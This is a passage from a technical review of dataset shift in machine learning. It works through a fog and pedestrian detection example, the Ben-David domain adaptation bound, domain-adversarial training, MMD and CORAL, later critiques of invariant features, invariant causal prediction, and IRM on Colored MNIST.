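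Source component shift comes in three forms. In the mixture form, each example comes from one unrecorded source, such as one kind of weather, and a change in the proportions of the sources is a latent shift.

The factor form has several influences acting on every example at once:

P(x,y) = (1/Z) exp(Σ_k α_k φ_k(x,y))

Each φ_k describes which input-label pairs an influence makes more or less likely, α_k is the strength of that influence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The φ_k stay fixed while the strengths change. One factor might make blurred images more likely, and another might make pedestrians less likely in dark images. As the days get shorter, the strengths of both can rise without any frame belonging to one factor or the other.

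In the mixing form, each measurement is a combination of the sources. A pixel in a street scene adds up light from the sky, the street lamps and the car's own headlights, and at dusk their shares change in every pixel. If the training data include some foggy frames, giving those frames more weight can imitate a foggier climate, but no weighting of daylight frames will produce the light of dusk, so the engineer has to alter the images or collect new ones.

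### Why a hidden cause can change P(Y|X)

Storkey uses the causal diagrams behind these types to warn that dataset shift can invalidate a model of P(Y|X). As long as the distribution stays the same, P(y|x)P(x) and P(x|y)P(y) describe it equally well, so a model of P(Y|X) can predict well even if the inputs don't cause the labels. Dataset shift, however, amounts to an intervention on some variable, possibly a latent one. If the data arise by drawing x and then letting x determine the chances of y, an intervention on x leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. If the data arise in another way, Storkey argues, the intervention will change P(Y|X) and invalidate the fitted model.

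The blurred smudge on the foggy coast was such a case. Storkey states the conclusion without exceptions, which is slightly too strong. If the weather can be fully determined from the image, P(Y|X) does not change.

### The fog example

A small calculation shows how badly the standard corrections can do. Suppose that a detector looks at a patch of the frame and gives either a strong or a weak response, and that this response is the only input X to the final decision. Pedestrians are present in 20% of cases, whatever the weather. The chance of a weak response depends on both pedestrian and weather:

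| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response if there is a pedestrian | 5% | 60% |
| Weak response if there is none | 90% | 95% |

Fog covers 5% of the source images and 50% of the target images. Nothing else changes. Among pedestrians, the share who give a weak response is a weighted average of the two kinds of weather:

Source: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

Target: 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 60% = 32.5%

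For non-pedestrians the same sum gives 90.25% and 92.5%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a weak response hides a pedestrian:

Source: 0.2 × 0.0775 / (0.2 × 0.0775 + 0.8 × 0.9025) = 2.1%

Target: 0.2 × 0.325 / (0.2 × 0.325 + 0.8 × 0.925) = 8.1%

| | Source, 5% fog | Target, 50% fog |
|---|---|---|
| P(pedestrian) | 20% | 20% |
| P(weak) | 73.75% | 80.5% |
| P(pedestrian given weak) | 2.1% | 8.1% |
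| P(pedestrian given strong) | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| P(weak given pedestrian) | 7.75% | 32.5% |
| P(weak given no pedestrian) | 90.25% | 92.5% |

Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed. If missing a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 5%. It should therefore ignore weak responses in the source and brake for them in the target.

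Importance weighting can't detect this. It gives every strong response a weight of 0.74 and every weak one a weight of 0.805/0.7375, or 1.09, so pedestrians still make up 2.1% of the weak responses.

The correction for label shift does no better if the engineer knows the class proportions. They are 20% in both places, the ratio Q(y)/P(y) is 1, and the estimate stays at 2.1%. If the engineer estimates the proportions from the confusion matrix, the result gets worse. Strong responses have fallen from 26.25% to 19.5% of the total. In the source, the detector responded strongly to 92.25% of pedestrians and 9.75% of everything else, so the formula gives

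q = (19.5 − 9.75) / (92.25 − 9.75) = 11.8%

The method counts pedestrians hidden by fog as absent. Using 11.8% in the correction lowers the estimated chance that a pedestrian is present when the response is weak from 2.1% to 1.1%, but the true chance is 8.1%. The calculation runs without any error because the matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues also offer a test that compares the predictor's outputs in source and target. With enough images, it would detect a change, but it can identify the change as one in P(Y) only if P(X|Y) is constant, and here the fog changes P(X|Y).

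If the engineers logged the weather in the source and know how foggy the target is, they can weight each example by Q(u)/P(u), and the estimate becomes 8.1%. Without a log, they could at least use a few labelled images from the target to detect wrong answers. Storkey thought that "only the most foolhardy practitioner" would rely on a correction for dataset shift without ever checking it on the target.

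### One set of terms

By 2012, inconsistent terminology was hindering research. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that most researchers used "covariate shift" for a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed, while Cieslak and Chawla had used it for a change in P(Y|X) caused by a latent variable. Another paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent. The scheme proposed by Moreno-Torres and colleagues first divides tasks by causal direction into X→Y tasks, where the inputs determine the label, and Y→X tasks, where the label determines the inputs.

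| Name | In X→Y tasks | In Y→X tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) doesn't | Not applicable |
| Prior probability shift | Not applicable | P(Y) changes, P(X\|Y) doesn't |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) changes, P(X) doesn't | P(X\|Y) changes, P(Y) doesn't |
| Other shifts | Both change | Both change |

(Confusion is hard to stamp out. The paper's closing summary defines prior probability shift with P(Y|X) fixed, which contradicts its own formal definition.)

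Moreno-Torres and colleagues also separate the shifts from their causes. They treat sample selection bias, one of Storkey's types of shift, as a cause whose effect depends on how the selection works. Selection that depends only on x can produce covariate shift, and selection that depends only on y can produce prior probability shift. Suppose that, in the fog example, a test driver stays at home on foggy days. Selection then depends on the weather, which is neither x nor y. The training data include too few pedestrians among the weak responses, so selection is related to y even for a given x. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that such selection can produce any of the named shifts.

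The fog example is concept shift, because a pedestrian causes the response and P(Y) stays at 20%. If the task were treated as X→Y, both P(X) and P(Y|X) would have changed, and the shift would have to be classified as "other". The same would be true if people walked less in fog, since P(Y) would then change as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that researchers usually leave these other shifts out because they are rarer and because "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The claim that they are rare looks doubtful, since any hidden cause that affects both inputs and labels can produce one. They are impossible to solve only if nobody knows anything more about the change. In the fog example, it was enough to know that one variable was responsible and to have a log of it.

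### Latent shift and correlation shift

It therefore helps to classify a shift by what happens to the hidden variable, U. A latent shift changes only the distribution of U, P(U), as when fog becomes more common. A correlation shift changes the relationship between U and the label, as in the tank example.

Either shift can affect the detector in the fog example. Suppose it is used in a town where fog is no more frequent than in the source, but comes in the early morning when people walk to work. Pedestrians now appear in 60% of foggy images and about 18% of clear ones, so the overall rate is still 20%.

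| Group | Source | Latent shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, pedestrian | 19% | 10% | 17% |
| Clear, no pedestrian | 76% | 40% | 78% |
| Fog, pedestrian | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Fog, no pedestrian | 4% | 40% | 2% |
| P(pedestrian given weak) | 2.1% | 8.1% | 3.5% |

In the correlation shift neither the share of fog nor the share of pedestrians has moved, yet a weak response is more likely to hide a pedestrian than it was in the source. With U as the weather alone, this is not a latent shift, because P(Y|U) has changed. But suppose that U stands for the whole group, weather and label together. Writing g for a group, the distribution of inputs is

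P(x) = Σ_g P(g) P(x|g)

A foggy image with a pedestrian looks the same in both places, so P(x|g) is constant. The label is part of g and can't vary within a group. Since only P(g) has changed, the correlation shift in the weather is a latent shift in the group, and weighting each source example by Q(g)/P(g) corrects it.

This approach lets one formula cover both, but the engineer needs more information to use it. A weather service can report how foggy a town is, but calculating the share of foggy images with pedestrians requires target labels, which nobody has. The weights also work only if every group occurs in the source. In the versions of the tank story where every tank stood in sunshine, the source has no photographs of tanks under cloud to give more weight to.

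## Making training and test features indistinguishable, 2006 to 2019

Weighting can't help a car that filmed only in clear weather, because it has no foggy frames to give more weight to. From 2006, researchers developed a remedy that changes the features instead. They reasoned that if the representation Φ(X) has the same distribution for source and target images, a predictor trained on one should work on the other. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation, and the source and target are its two "domains". It requires labelled source images and unlabelled target images, but no record of the weather. If the source is a dry summer and the target is the next winter, features that don't reveal the domain should also lose the obvious traces of snow.

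### A bound on the target error

The case for hiding the domain rests on a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a first version in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, and a refined one in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let R_P[h] and R_Q[h] be the error rates of a predictor h on the source and the target. In the 2010 version, every predictor in a family H satisfies

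R_Q[h] ≤ R_P[h] + ½ d(P,Q) + λ

R_P[h] is the source error, which a held-out set measures. The divergence d(P,Q) depends on how often pairs of predictors disagree:

d(P,Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|

If two detectors in the family disagree on 3% of summer frames and 40% of winter ones, the divergence is at least 0.74. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so the divergence can be estimated with unlabelled target images. The joint error λ is the smallest value of R_P[h] + R_Q[h] that any single predictor in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no predictor in the family does well on both distributions, and source labels are a poor guide to the target. Measuring λ does require target labels.

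The proof is short. Let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

R_Q[h] ≤ R_Q[h*] + Q(h ≠ h*)

≤ R_Q[h*] + P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(P,Q)

≤ R_Q[h*] + R_P[h] + R_P[h*] + ½ d(P,Q)

The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source, which differs from it by at most half the divergence. The third line holds because h and h* can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong there. The errors of h* on the source and target add up to λ.

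In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues estimated a similar divergence by training a classifier to tell source from target. If its error rate on an equal mix is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right. They tried this on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. They compared the original three million word features with two 200-feature versions, one made by random projection and the other by structural correspondence learning, which relates words to others that are frequent in both kinds of text. The third column below converts their divergences back into error rates.

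| Features | Training loss on source | Error in telling the domains apart | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 45% | 21.6% |

Random projection makes the domains almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning does, but it also discards information the tagger needs. (The original paper's statement that random projection beat the original features contradicts its own table.) Only structural correspondence learning has both a low training loss and a low divergence, and it gives the lowest target error. These results are consistent with the theory, but three representations are too few to test it.

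To turn the theorem into a method, Ben-David and colleagues assumed in their 2006 paper that λ is small for any reasonable representation, which leaves the source error and the divergence to minimise. They knew that one could construct labelling rules that look simple on the source and are far from simple on the target, but they believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if the family of predictors is rich enough.

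### Domain-adversarial training

Their paper suggested an algorithm that would minimise both quantities directly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) presented one for deep networks, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described it in full in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*.

The network has three parts. A feature extractor with parameters θ_f turns each image into Φ(x). A label predictor with parameters θ_y computes the label from Φ(x), and its loss counts only source images, since only those have labels. A domain classifier with parameters θ_d receives the same Φ(x) and estimates whether the image came from the source or the target. Its loss counts images from both. Training combines the two losses in one objective:

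E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_label(θ_f, θ_y) − α L_domain(θ_f, θ_d)

The weight α sets how much hiding the domain matters compared with predicting labels. Training looks for a saddle point, at which θ_f and θ_y minimise E while θ_d maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising E over θ_d means making the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over θ_f means finding features that serve the label predictor and leave even a good domain classifier guessing. With learning rate μ, each training step makes these changes:

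θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_label/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ α ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_label/∂θ_f − α ∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

Without the minus sign inside the last bracket, this would be ordinary training on two tasks at once, and the features would come to reveal the domain. Ganin and colleagues get the minus sign from a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies derivatives by −1 as they travel back through the network during training. Everything else is standard software, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

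Suppose one of the extractor's parameters controls how strongly the features respond to overall brightness. Increasing it lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and, because snow makes winter frames bright, lowers the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. The slope of E is then −0.2 + 0.5α. With α = 1 the slope is +0.3, so the training step reduces the response to brightness. With α = 0.1 it is −0.15, and the response grows. The choice of α therefore determines whether the response shrinks or grows, but tuning α in the usual way would require target labels. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target examples, trained a second classifier on those examples and labels, and checked the second one against held-out source labels.

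In their best-known experiment, the source is MNIST, a standard set of labelled handwritten digits on a plain background. To make the target, MNIST-M, they took patches of colour photographs and inverted the pixels that each digit covered, which left the digits easy for people to read. They trained the network on batches of 128 images, half from each domain, and raised α from 0 towards 1 so that an untrained domain classifier would not disturb the features early on. A network trained on MNIST alone classified 52.25% of the MNIST-M digits correctly. Adversarial training, which used no MNIST-M labels, raised this to 76.66%. That closed a little over half of the gap to a network trained on MNIST-M with labels, which reached 95.96%.

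MNIST to MNIST-M is a favourable case because the photographic background changes the images but not the digits, and since MNIST-M reuses MNIST digits, each digit should be about equally common in both. When the target was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training from MNIST did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 25%. In twelve experiments on product reviews, for example with book reviews as the source and DVD reviews as the target, the same network averaged 76.3% accuracy with the domain classifier and 76.1% without it.

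Marginalized stacked denoising autoencoders, an earlier method for learning text features, made the domains of the review data easier to tell apart and still improved accuracy on the target. This is consistent with the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, which gives only an upper limit on the error, though Ganin and colleagues remark that the two seem to conflict. The result shows that low divergence isn't necessary for good transfer.

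### Matching means and covariances

A network can also match the two feature distributions without a second classifier, by penalising a formula for the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such formula. It uses a kernel k(z, z′), a measure of how similar two feature values are, for instance exp(−(z − z′)²/2) for a single number. With z, z′ drawn from the source features and t, t′ from the target features,

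MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(z, t)]

This is the average similarity within the source, plus that within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which the kernel maps each value to a point in a larger space and MMD is the distance between the two average points. For kernels called characteristic, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies an MMD penalty that combines several kernels to the last three layers of an image network, which are the most specific to the original task. It freezes the first three layers because their features are general, and fine-tunes the two in between.

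CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The original method, in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), changes the source features once and involves no training of the network. It first whitens them, which removes their correlations and gives each the same variance, and then "recolours" them with the covariance of the target. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices and each row of Z holds the features of one source image, this amounts to

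Z′ = Z C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

after which an ordinary classifier trains on Z′. *Deep CORAL* (2016) turns the idea into a penalty for training a network with d features:

L_CORAL = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) argues for training on this penalty and the classification loss together, because the classification loss alone tends to overfit the source. Training on the penalty alone would be no better, because a network that outputs the same features for every image has a CORAL penalty of zero.

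A single feature shows how the measures differ. Suppose it takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in the source, and −2 and 2 equally often in the target. Both means are 0, so matching means without a kernel would reveal no difference. The variances are 1 and 4, so the CORAL penalty is ¼ × (1 − 4)² = 2.25, and with the kernel above MMD² is 0.45. If the target feature is instead 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 one eighth of the time each, its variance is also 1 and the CORAL penalty falls to zero, but MMD² is still 0.15. A domain classifier would also detect this difference if it were flexible enough.

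Ganin and colleagues compared their method with two that match means, on photographs of office objects. The source was pictures from Amazon and the target was webcam images. A network with no adaptation scored 64.2%, an earlier method based on MMD 61.8%, the Deep Adaptation Network 68.5% and adversarial training 73.0%. (Larger comparisons since then have been less kind to all such methods.)

### Aligned features, reversed labels

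*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that the target error can be as large as 100% even when the features match perfectly and the source error is close to zero. In its example, the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. One simple rule, "1 between −½ and 1½", labels every source and target input correctly, so λ = 0.

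Now let the representation be Φ(x) = x + 1 for source inputs and Φ(x) = x − 1 for target inputs. (One function can do both, since the inputs have different signs.) Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier could separate them. But label 1 now belongs to features above ½ in the source and to features below ½ in the target. Whatever a predictor answers for a given feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

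R_P[h] + R_Q[h] = 1

and the better the predictor does on the source, the worse it does on the target. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds. The representation has raised λ from 0 to 1, and no term in the training objective registers the change.

Unlabelled data can't reveal the mistake, because Φ(x) = 2 − x for target inputs would have matched the features just as well and also aligned the labels. Reverse validation would fail too. If the first classifier gets every target label backwards, the second classifier, trained on those labels, learns the reversed rule, which is correct on the source.

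The tank example contains a less artificial version. If the link between weather and tanks reverses, neither clue alone distinguishes source images from target images, but the two clues agree in 77% of source images and only 23% of target images.

| Features kept | Source error | Best accuracy in telling the domains apart | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and shape | 5% | 77% | 95% |
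| Shape only | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Brightness only | 5% | 50% | 95% |

A domain penalty pushes the network to drop one of the clues, and the label loss determines which. In this case, domain-adversarial training would drop shape and rely on the weather. Its own measurements would still look excellent, because the source error would be low and the domain classifier would do no better than chance.

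### When the proportions of labels differ

In those examples, half the cases are positive in both domains. If the proportions differ, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable, whichever features the network finds. A predictor computes its answer from Φ(X) alone, so if Φ(X) has the same distribution in source and target, the predictions do too. The detector therefore reports a pedestrian in the same share r of frames in both domains.

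Say that pedestrians appear in 50% of the source frames and 90% of the target frames. A detector that reports them in 60% of the source frames must be wrong on at least 10%, and in general the error rate is at least the difference between the reported share and the true one:

R_P[h] ≥ |r − 0.5| and R_Q[h] ≥ |0.9 − r|

R_P[h] + R_Q[h] ≥ |r − 0.5| + |0.9 − r| ≥ 0.4

The source and target error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. A detector with no errors on the source has r = 0.5 and misses at least 40% of all target frames. Giving the target its own feature extractor doesn't help, because the argument uses only the distribution of the features.

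The bound is weaker when alignment is imperfect. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to any set of feature values. The shares the detector reports in the two domains can then differ by up to δ, and its error rates sum to at least 0.4 − δ. A detector that makes no errors in either domain therefore needs δ ≥ 0.4, which means a good enough classifier can identify the domain of at least 70% of images drawn equally from the two. In this case, a domain classifier that does no better than guessing is a sign that the detector is making errors in at least one domain.

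Zhao and colleagues prove a more general inequality of this kind:

R_P[h] + R_Q[h] ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Φ)², if d_Y ≥ d_Φ

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the label distributions of source and target, and d_Φ is the same distance between the feature distributions. For perfectly aligned features and the 50% and 90% above, the bound is only about 7 points of error, so the direct count gives a much stronger result. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound need not be tight. In the example with reversed labels, it is zero even though the errors add up to one.

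It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained adversarial networks on pairs of digit datasets whose label proportions differ. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy continued to rise. They take the decline as confirmation of the theory, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce the same curve. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline on the office photographs, and it became worse when they switched the domain classifier off.

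Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath ran a cleaner test in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). They used MNIST as both source and target, but removed one digit after another from the target. No adaptation is necessary here, since the source already contains every kind of image in the target. Adversarial training still did steadily worse as they removed more digits. Only the label proportions changed, so this experiment isolates the cause. With MNIST-M as the target, adversarial training helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

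### Lost information and missing overlap

The same paper makes a more basic criticism of how researchers had used the bound. When applied to features instead of raw inputs, the bound covers only predictors that work through Φ(X). Because this family is smaller, the divergence can only stay the same or fall, and λ can only stay the same or rise. Minimising the source error and the divergence may therefore raise λ enough that the total does not fall, and nobody can measure λ without target labels.

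Λ rises because a representation can map inputs that should be kept distinct to the same features. Even if P(Y|X) is the same in source and target, P(Y|Φ(X)) can differ, because it averages P(y|x) over all the inputs x that Φ maps to the same features, weighted by how common each input is in the domain.

This can do harm, as a variant of the fog example shows. Suppose each image reveals whether there is fog, as well as giving a strong or weak response. A weak response hides a pedestrian in 1.4% of clear images and 13.6% of foggy ones, in both the source and the target, so this is covariate shift and the best predictor can stay the same. At the same 5% threshold for braking, the car should ignore weak responses in clear air and brake for them in fog. But fog rises from 5% of images to 50%, so anyone who can see it can identify the domain 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.4% from the response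 alone. A strong enough penalty on revealing the domain would remove the information about fog and keep the response, turning a harmless covariate shift into a harmful latent shift. With only the response, as in the original example, the car ignores every weak response and misses 32.5% of the pedestrians in the target. If it could also see the fog, it would miss 2.5%, though it would brake on every foggy frame.

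Training does not appear to have lost information in this way in the digit experiment. Johansson and colleagues froze the adversarially trained features and fitted a new label predictor on top with target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, and the errors came from the original label predictor, which applied the wrong rule to them.

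Their other criticism concerns overlap. If every kind of target image also occurs in the source, weighting can in principle recover the right predictor, and equal frequencies are unnecessary. A penalty such as MMD ignores this distinction. Johansson and colleagues draw one pair of distributions in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it doesn't, and MMD is larger for the pair with full coverage. They propose a bound that treats the two cases differently:

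R_Q[h] ≤ E_P[w(Φ(X)) loss] + M s + η

The weight w is the ratio of target to source density wherever the source density is at least a threshold ε, and 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss. The coverage term s is the extra probability the target has in regions where the source density is below ε; s is 0 for the pair with full coverage and 0.33 for the other. The last term, η, is the additional error on the target from information the representation has lost. If the input can be reconstructed from the features, η is zero, which is a reason to add a reconstruction task during training. Otherwise, η can't be observed.

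Where the source and target don't overlap, success depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. MNIST-M images are in colour and never occur in MNIST, yet adaptation between the two works, so some representation that predicts digits well must have nearly the same distribution in both. Johansson and colleagues show that even when a perfect representation exists, success isn't guaranteed. They divide a square into quarters, with the source in the upper left and lower right and the target in the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half. Height and horizontal position each have the same distribution in both domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. Height also predicts every target label, but the rule learned from horizontal position gets them all wrong. Height corresponds to shape in the tank example, and horizontal position to the weather.

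### Aligning less, or within each class

One response to these results is to require less alignment. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising the features only where the source density is much lower than the target density. If pedestrians make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, features that separate the classes perfectly are 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source for pedestrians, and 0.2 times as common for non-pedestrians. A penalty that begins only above a target-to-source ratio of 2 would not affect these features, so the 40-point minimum would no longer apply. The penalty would still allow the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example, because the densities there are equal everywhere.

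Another option is to correct for the label proportions before aligning. Each source pedestrian gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each empty frame a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so that pedestrians make up 90% of the weighted source data, as they do in the target. The engineer then aligns the weighted source features with the target features. The confusion matrix method for label shift can supply the weights, but it gives the wrong ones when a class looks different in the two domains, as in the fog example. Estimating the weights correctly therefore requires the good features that the weighting was supposed to help produce.

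*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the combination of invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. It replaces the requirement with a class-by-class one, called generalized label shift when it holds:

P(Φ(X) | Y = y) = Q(Φ(X) | Y = y) for every class y

Images of pedestrians must then have the same features in summer and winter, and so must empty frames, but pedestrians may be more common in one season. This condition is called independence from the domain given the label, and it seems the right requirement when the label causes the image. In the tank example, it favors the correct feature, shape, which responds to tanks in the same way in both collections, while brightness doesn't. The same choice arises when engineers have recorded the weather and want features independent of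 it.

Checking the condition, however, requires target labels. The model's own predictions are a common substitute, and they work if most of them are right. But suppose the detector has learned brightness and so labels every dark target image "tank". All of the images labeled "tank" are then dark, close to the 95% of source tanks that are dark. The shape feature indicates a tank in only 23% of them, compared with 80% of source tanks. The predicted labels therefore make brightness look like the stable feature and shape like the one to remove.

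## Seeking predictors that hold in every environment, 2016 to 2021

Another line of research avoids the need for target labels by using no target data at all. Researchers start from labelled data collected in several environments, such as different cities or days, and look for features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them:

P_e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same for every training environment e

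A model that predicts from such features is an invariant predictor. The features may still reveal that it is snowing, as long as a given feature value implies the same probability of a pedestrian in every environment. Researchers hope that a relationship that held through every change in the training data will also hold when the data changes again.

Suppose the tank detector trains on two collections of images, and half the images in each show tanks. Brightness matches the label in 95% of the first collection and 85% of the second, while the shape feature matches it in 80% of each.

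| What the detector knows | P(tank), first collection | P(tank), second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 95% | 85% |
| Shape reports a tank | 80% | 80% |
| Dark, and shape reports a tank | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Dark, but shape reports no tank | 82.6% | 58.6% |

Only shape on its own predicts equally well in both collections. Brightness is more accurate than shape in each, so ordinary training would again rely on it. The evidence against brightness is that its accuracy differs between the collections, and an engineer who shuffles the images together loses that evidence.

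### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure (the journal version followed in 2016). They wanted to find causes. If we know all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same when something interferes with the other variables or with the causes themselves, provided that nothing interferes with Y. In the linear case, they assume that some set S* of variables satisfies

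Y = μ + Σ_{k in S*} γ_k X_k + ε in every environment

The coefficients γ_k and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in S*. The distribution of X can change in any way.

The procedure tests whether a regression on each subset of the variables has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It then returns the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

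Suppose we want to predict the depth of water on a road from the rainfall and the reading of a sensor that measures spray. In suitable units, depth is rainfall plus noise, and the sensor reading is depth plus noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Two cities differ only in the variance of their rainfall, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

| Variables used | Coefficients, city 1 | Coefficients, city 2 | Error variance, cities 1 and 2 | Result |
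|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Reject |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Accept |
| Spray | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Reject |
| Rainfall, spray | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Accept |

Rainfall is the only variable in both accepted subsets, so the procedure returns rainfall alone. Adding spray as a predictor would halve the error variance in these two cities, but the data do not show what would happen in a city with a worse sensor.

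If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and when S* is accepted, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. This is true for any collection of environments, but the intersection may be empty. With a single environment, the empty subset satisfies the hypothesis, so the procedure identifies no causes. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of identified causes but never shrink it.

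Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, and pixels cause very little. The main results also assume that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. Peters and colleagues sketch an extension for cases where the environment is independent of the hidden variable and has no direct effect on the target. The errors under the true coefficients then still have the same distribution in every environment, but ordinary regression no longer finds those coefficients, which makes the search much harder.

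### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a network to find the stable variables itself. Their method, usually called IRM, splits the predictor into a representation Φ and a final classifier w, and solves two nested problems:

minimise Σ_e R_e[w∘Φ] over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e[v∘Φ] over all classifiers v, for every training environment e

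Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on the pooled data. The constraint requires a single classifier to be optimal for these features in each environment separately. For the usual losses, the average of Y given Φ(X) must then be the same in all environments where the same feature values occur. With two labels, this is equivalent to requiring P(Y|Φ(X)) to be the same in those environments.

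The water example shows how this differs from hiding the domain. Rainfall has a different distribution in each city, so a method that matches feature distributions would have to discard or distort it, even though it is the stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with a similar example in which the noise in Y also varies between environments. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject the true cause, but IRM accepts it because the average of Y given the cause doesn't change.

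Solving the nested problem directly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment for each candidate Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and fixes w at the number 1:

minimise Σ_e ( R_e[Φ] + λ · (slope of R_e[w·Φ] at w = 1)² ) over Φ

The number w scales the predictions. If slightly raising or lowering w would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w isn't zero there, and the penalty applies.

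In the two tank collections, the label y is +1 for a tank and −1 for none. With the loss ½(f − y)², where f is the detector's output, the slope is the average of f² minus the average of f·y. A detector that uses only brightness minimizes its average loss on the pooled images by outputting ±0.8, and one that uses only shape does so by outputting ±0.6.

| Detector | Loss in the two collections | Slope in the two collections | Total objective |
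|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.8 | 0.10 and 0.26 | −0.08 and +0.08 | 0.36 + 0.0128λ |
| Shape, ±0.6 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0 and 0 | 0.64 |

More confident answers would suit the first collection, and less confident answers would suit the second. The shape detector has the lower total when λ is above about 22.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST's handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but they flip it at random in 25% of cases, so a predictor that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

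| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of the greyscale network, which can't use colour. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment as well as the training ones. They chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. An engineer who has no images from the target can't tune IRM this way, so 66.9% probably overstates what it would achieve in use.

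The result also depends on the label noise, because without it shape would predict every label and colour would be the weaker clue. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that if some rule makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training is a sensible way to look for it, although the training may need data from many environments.

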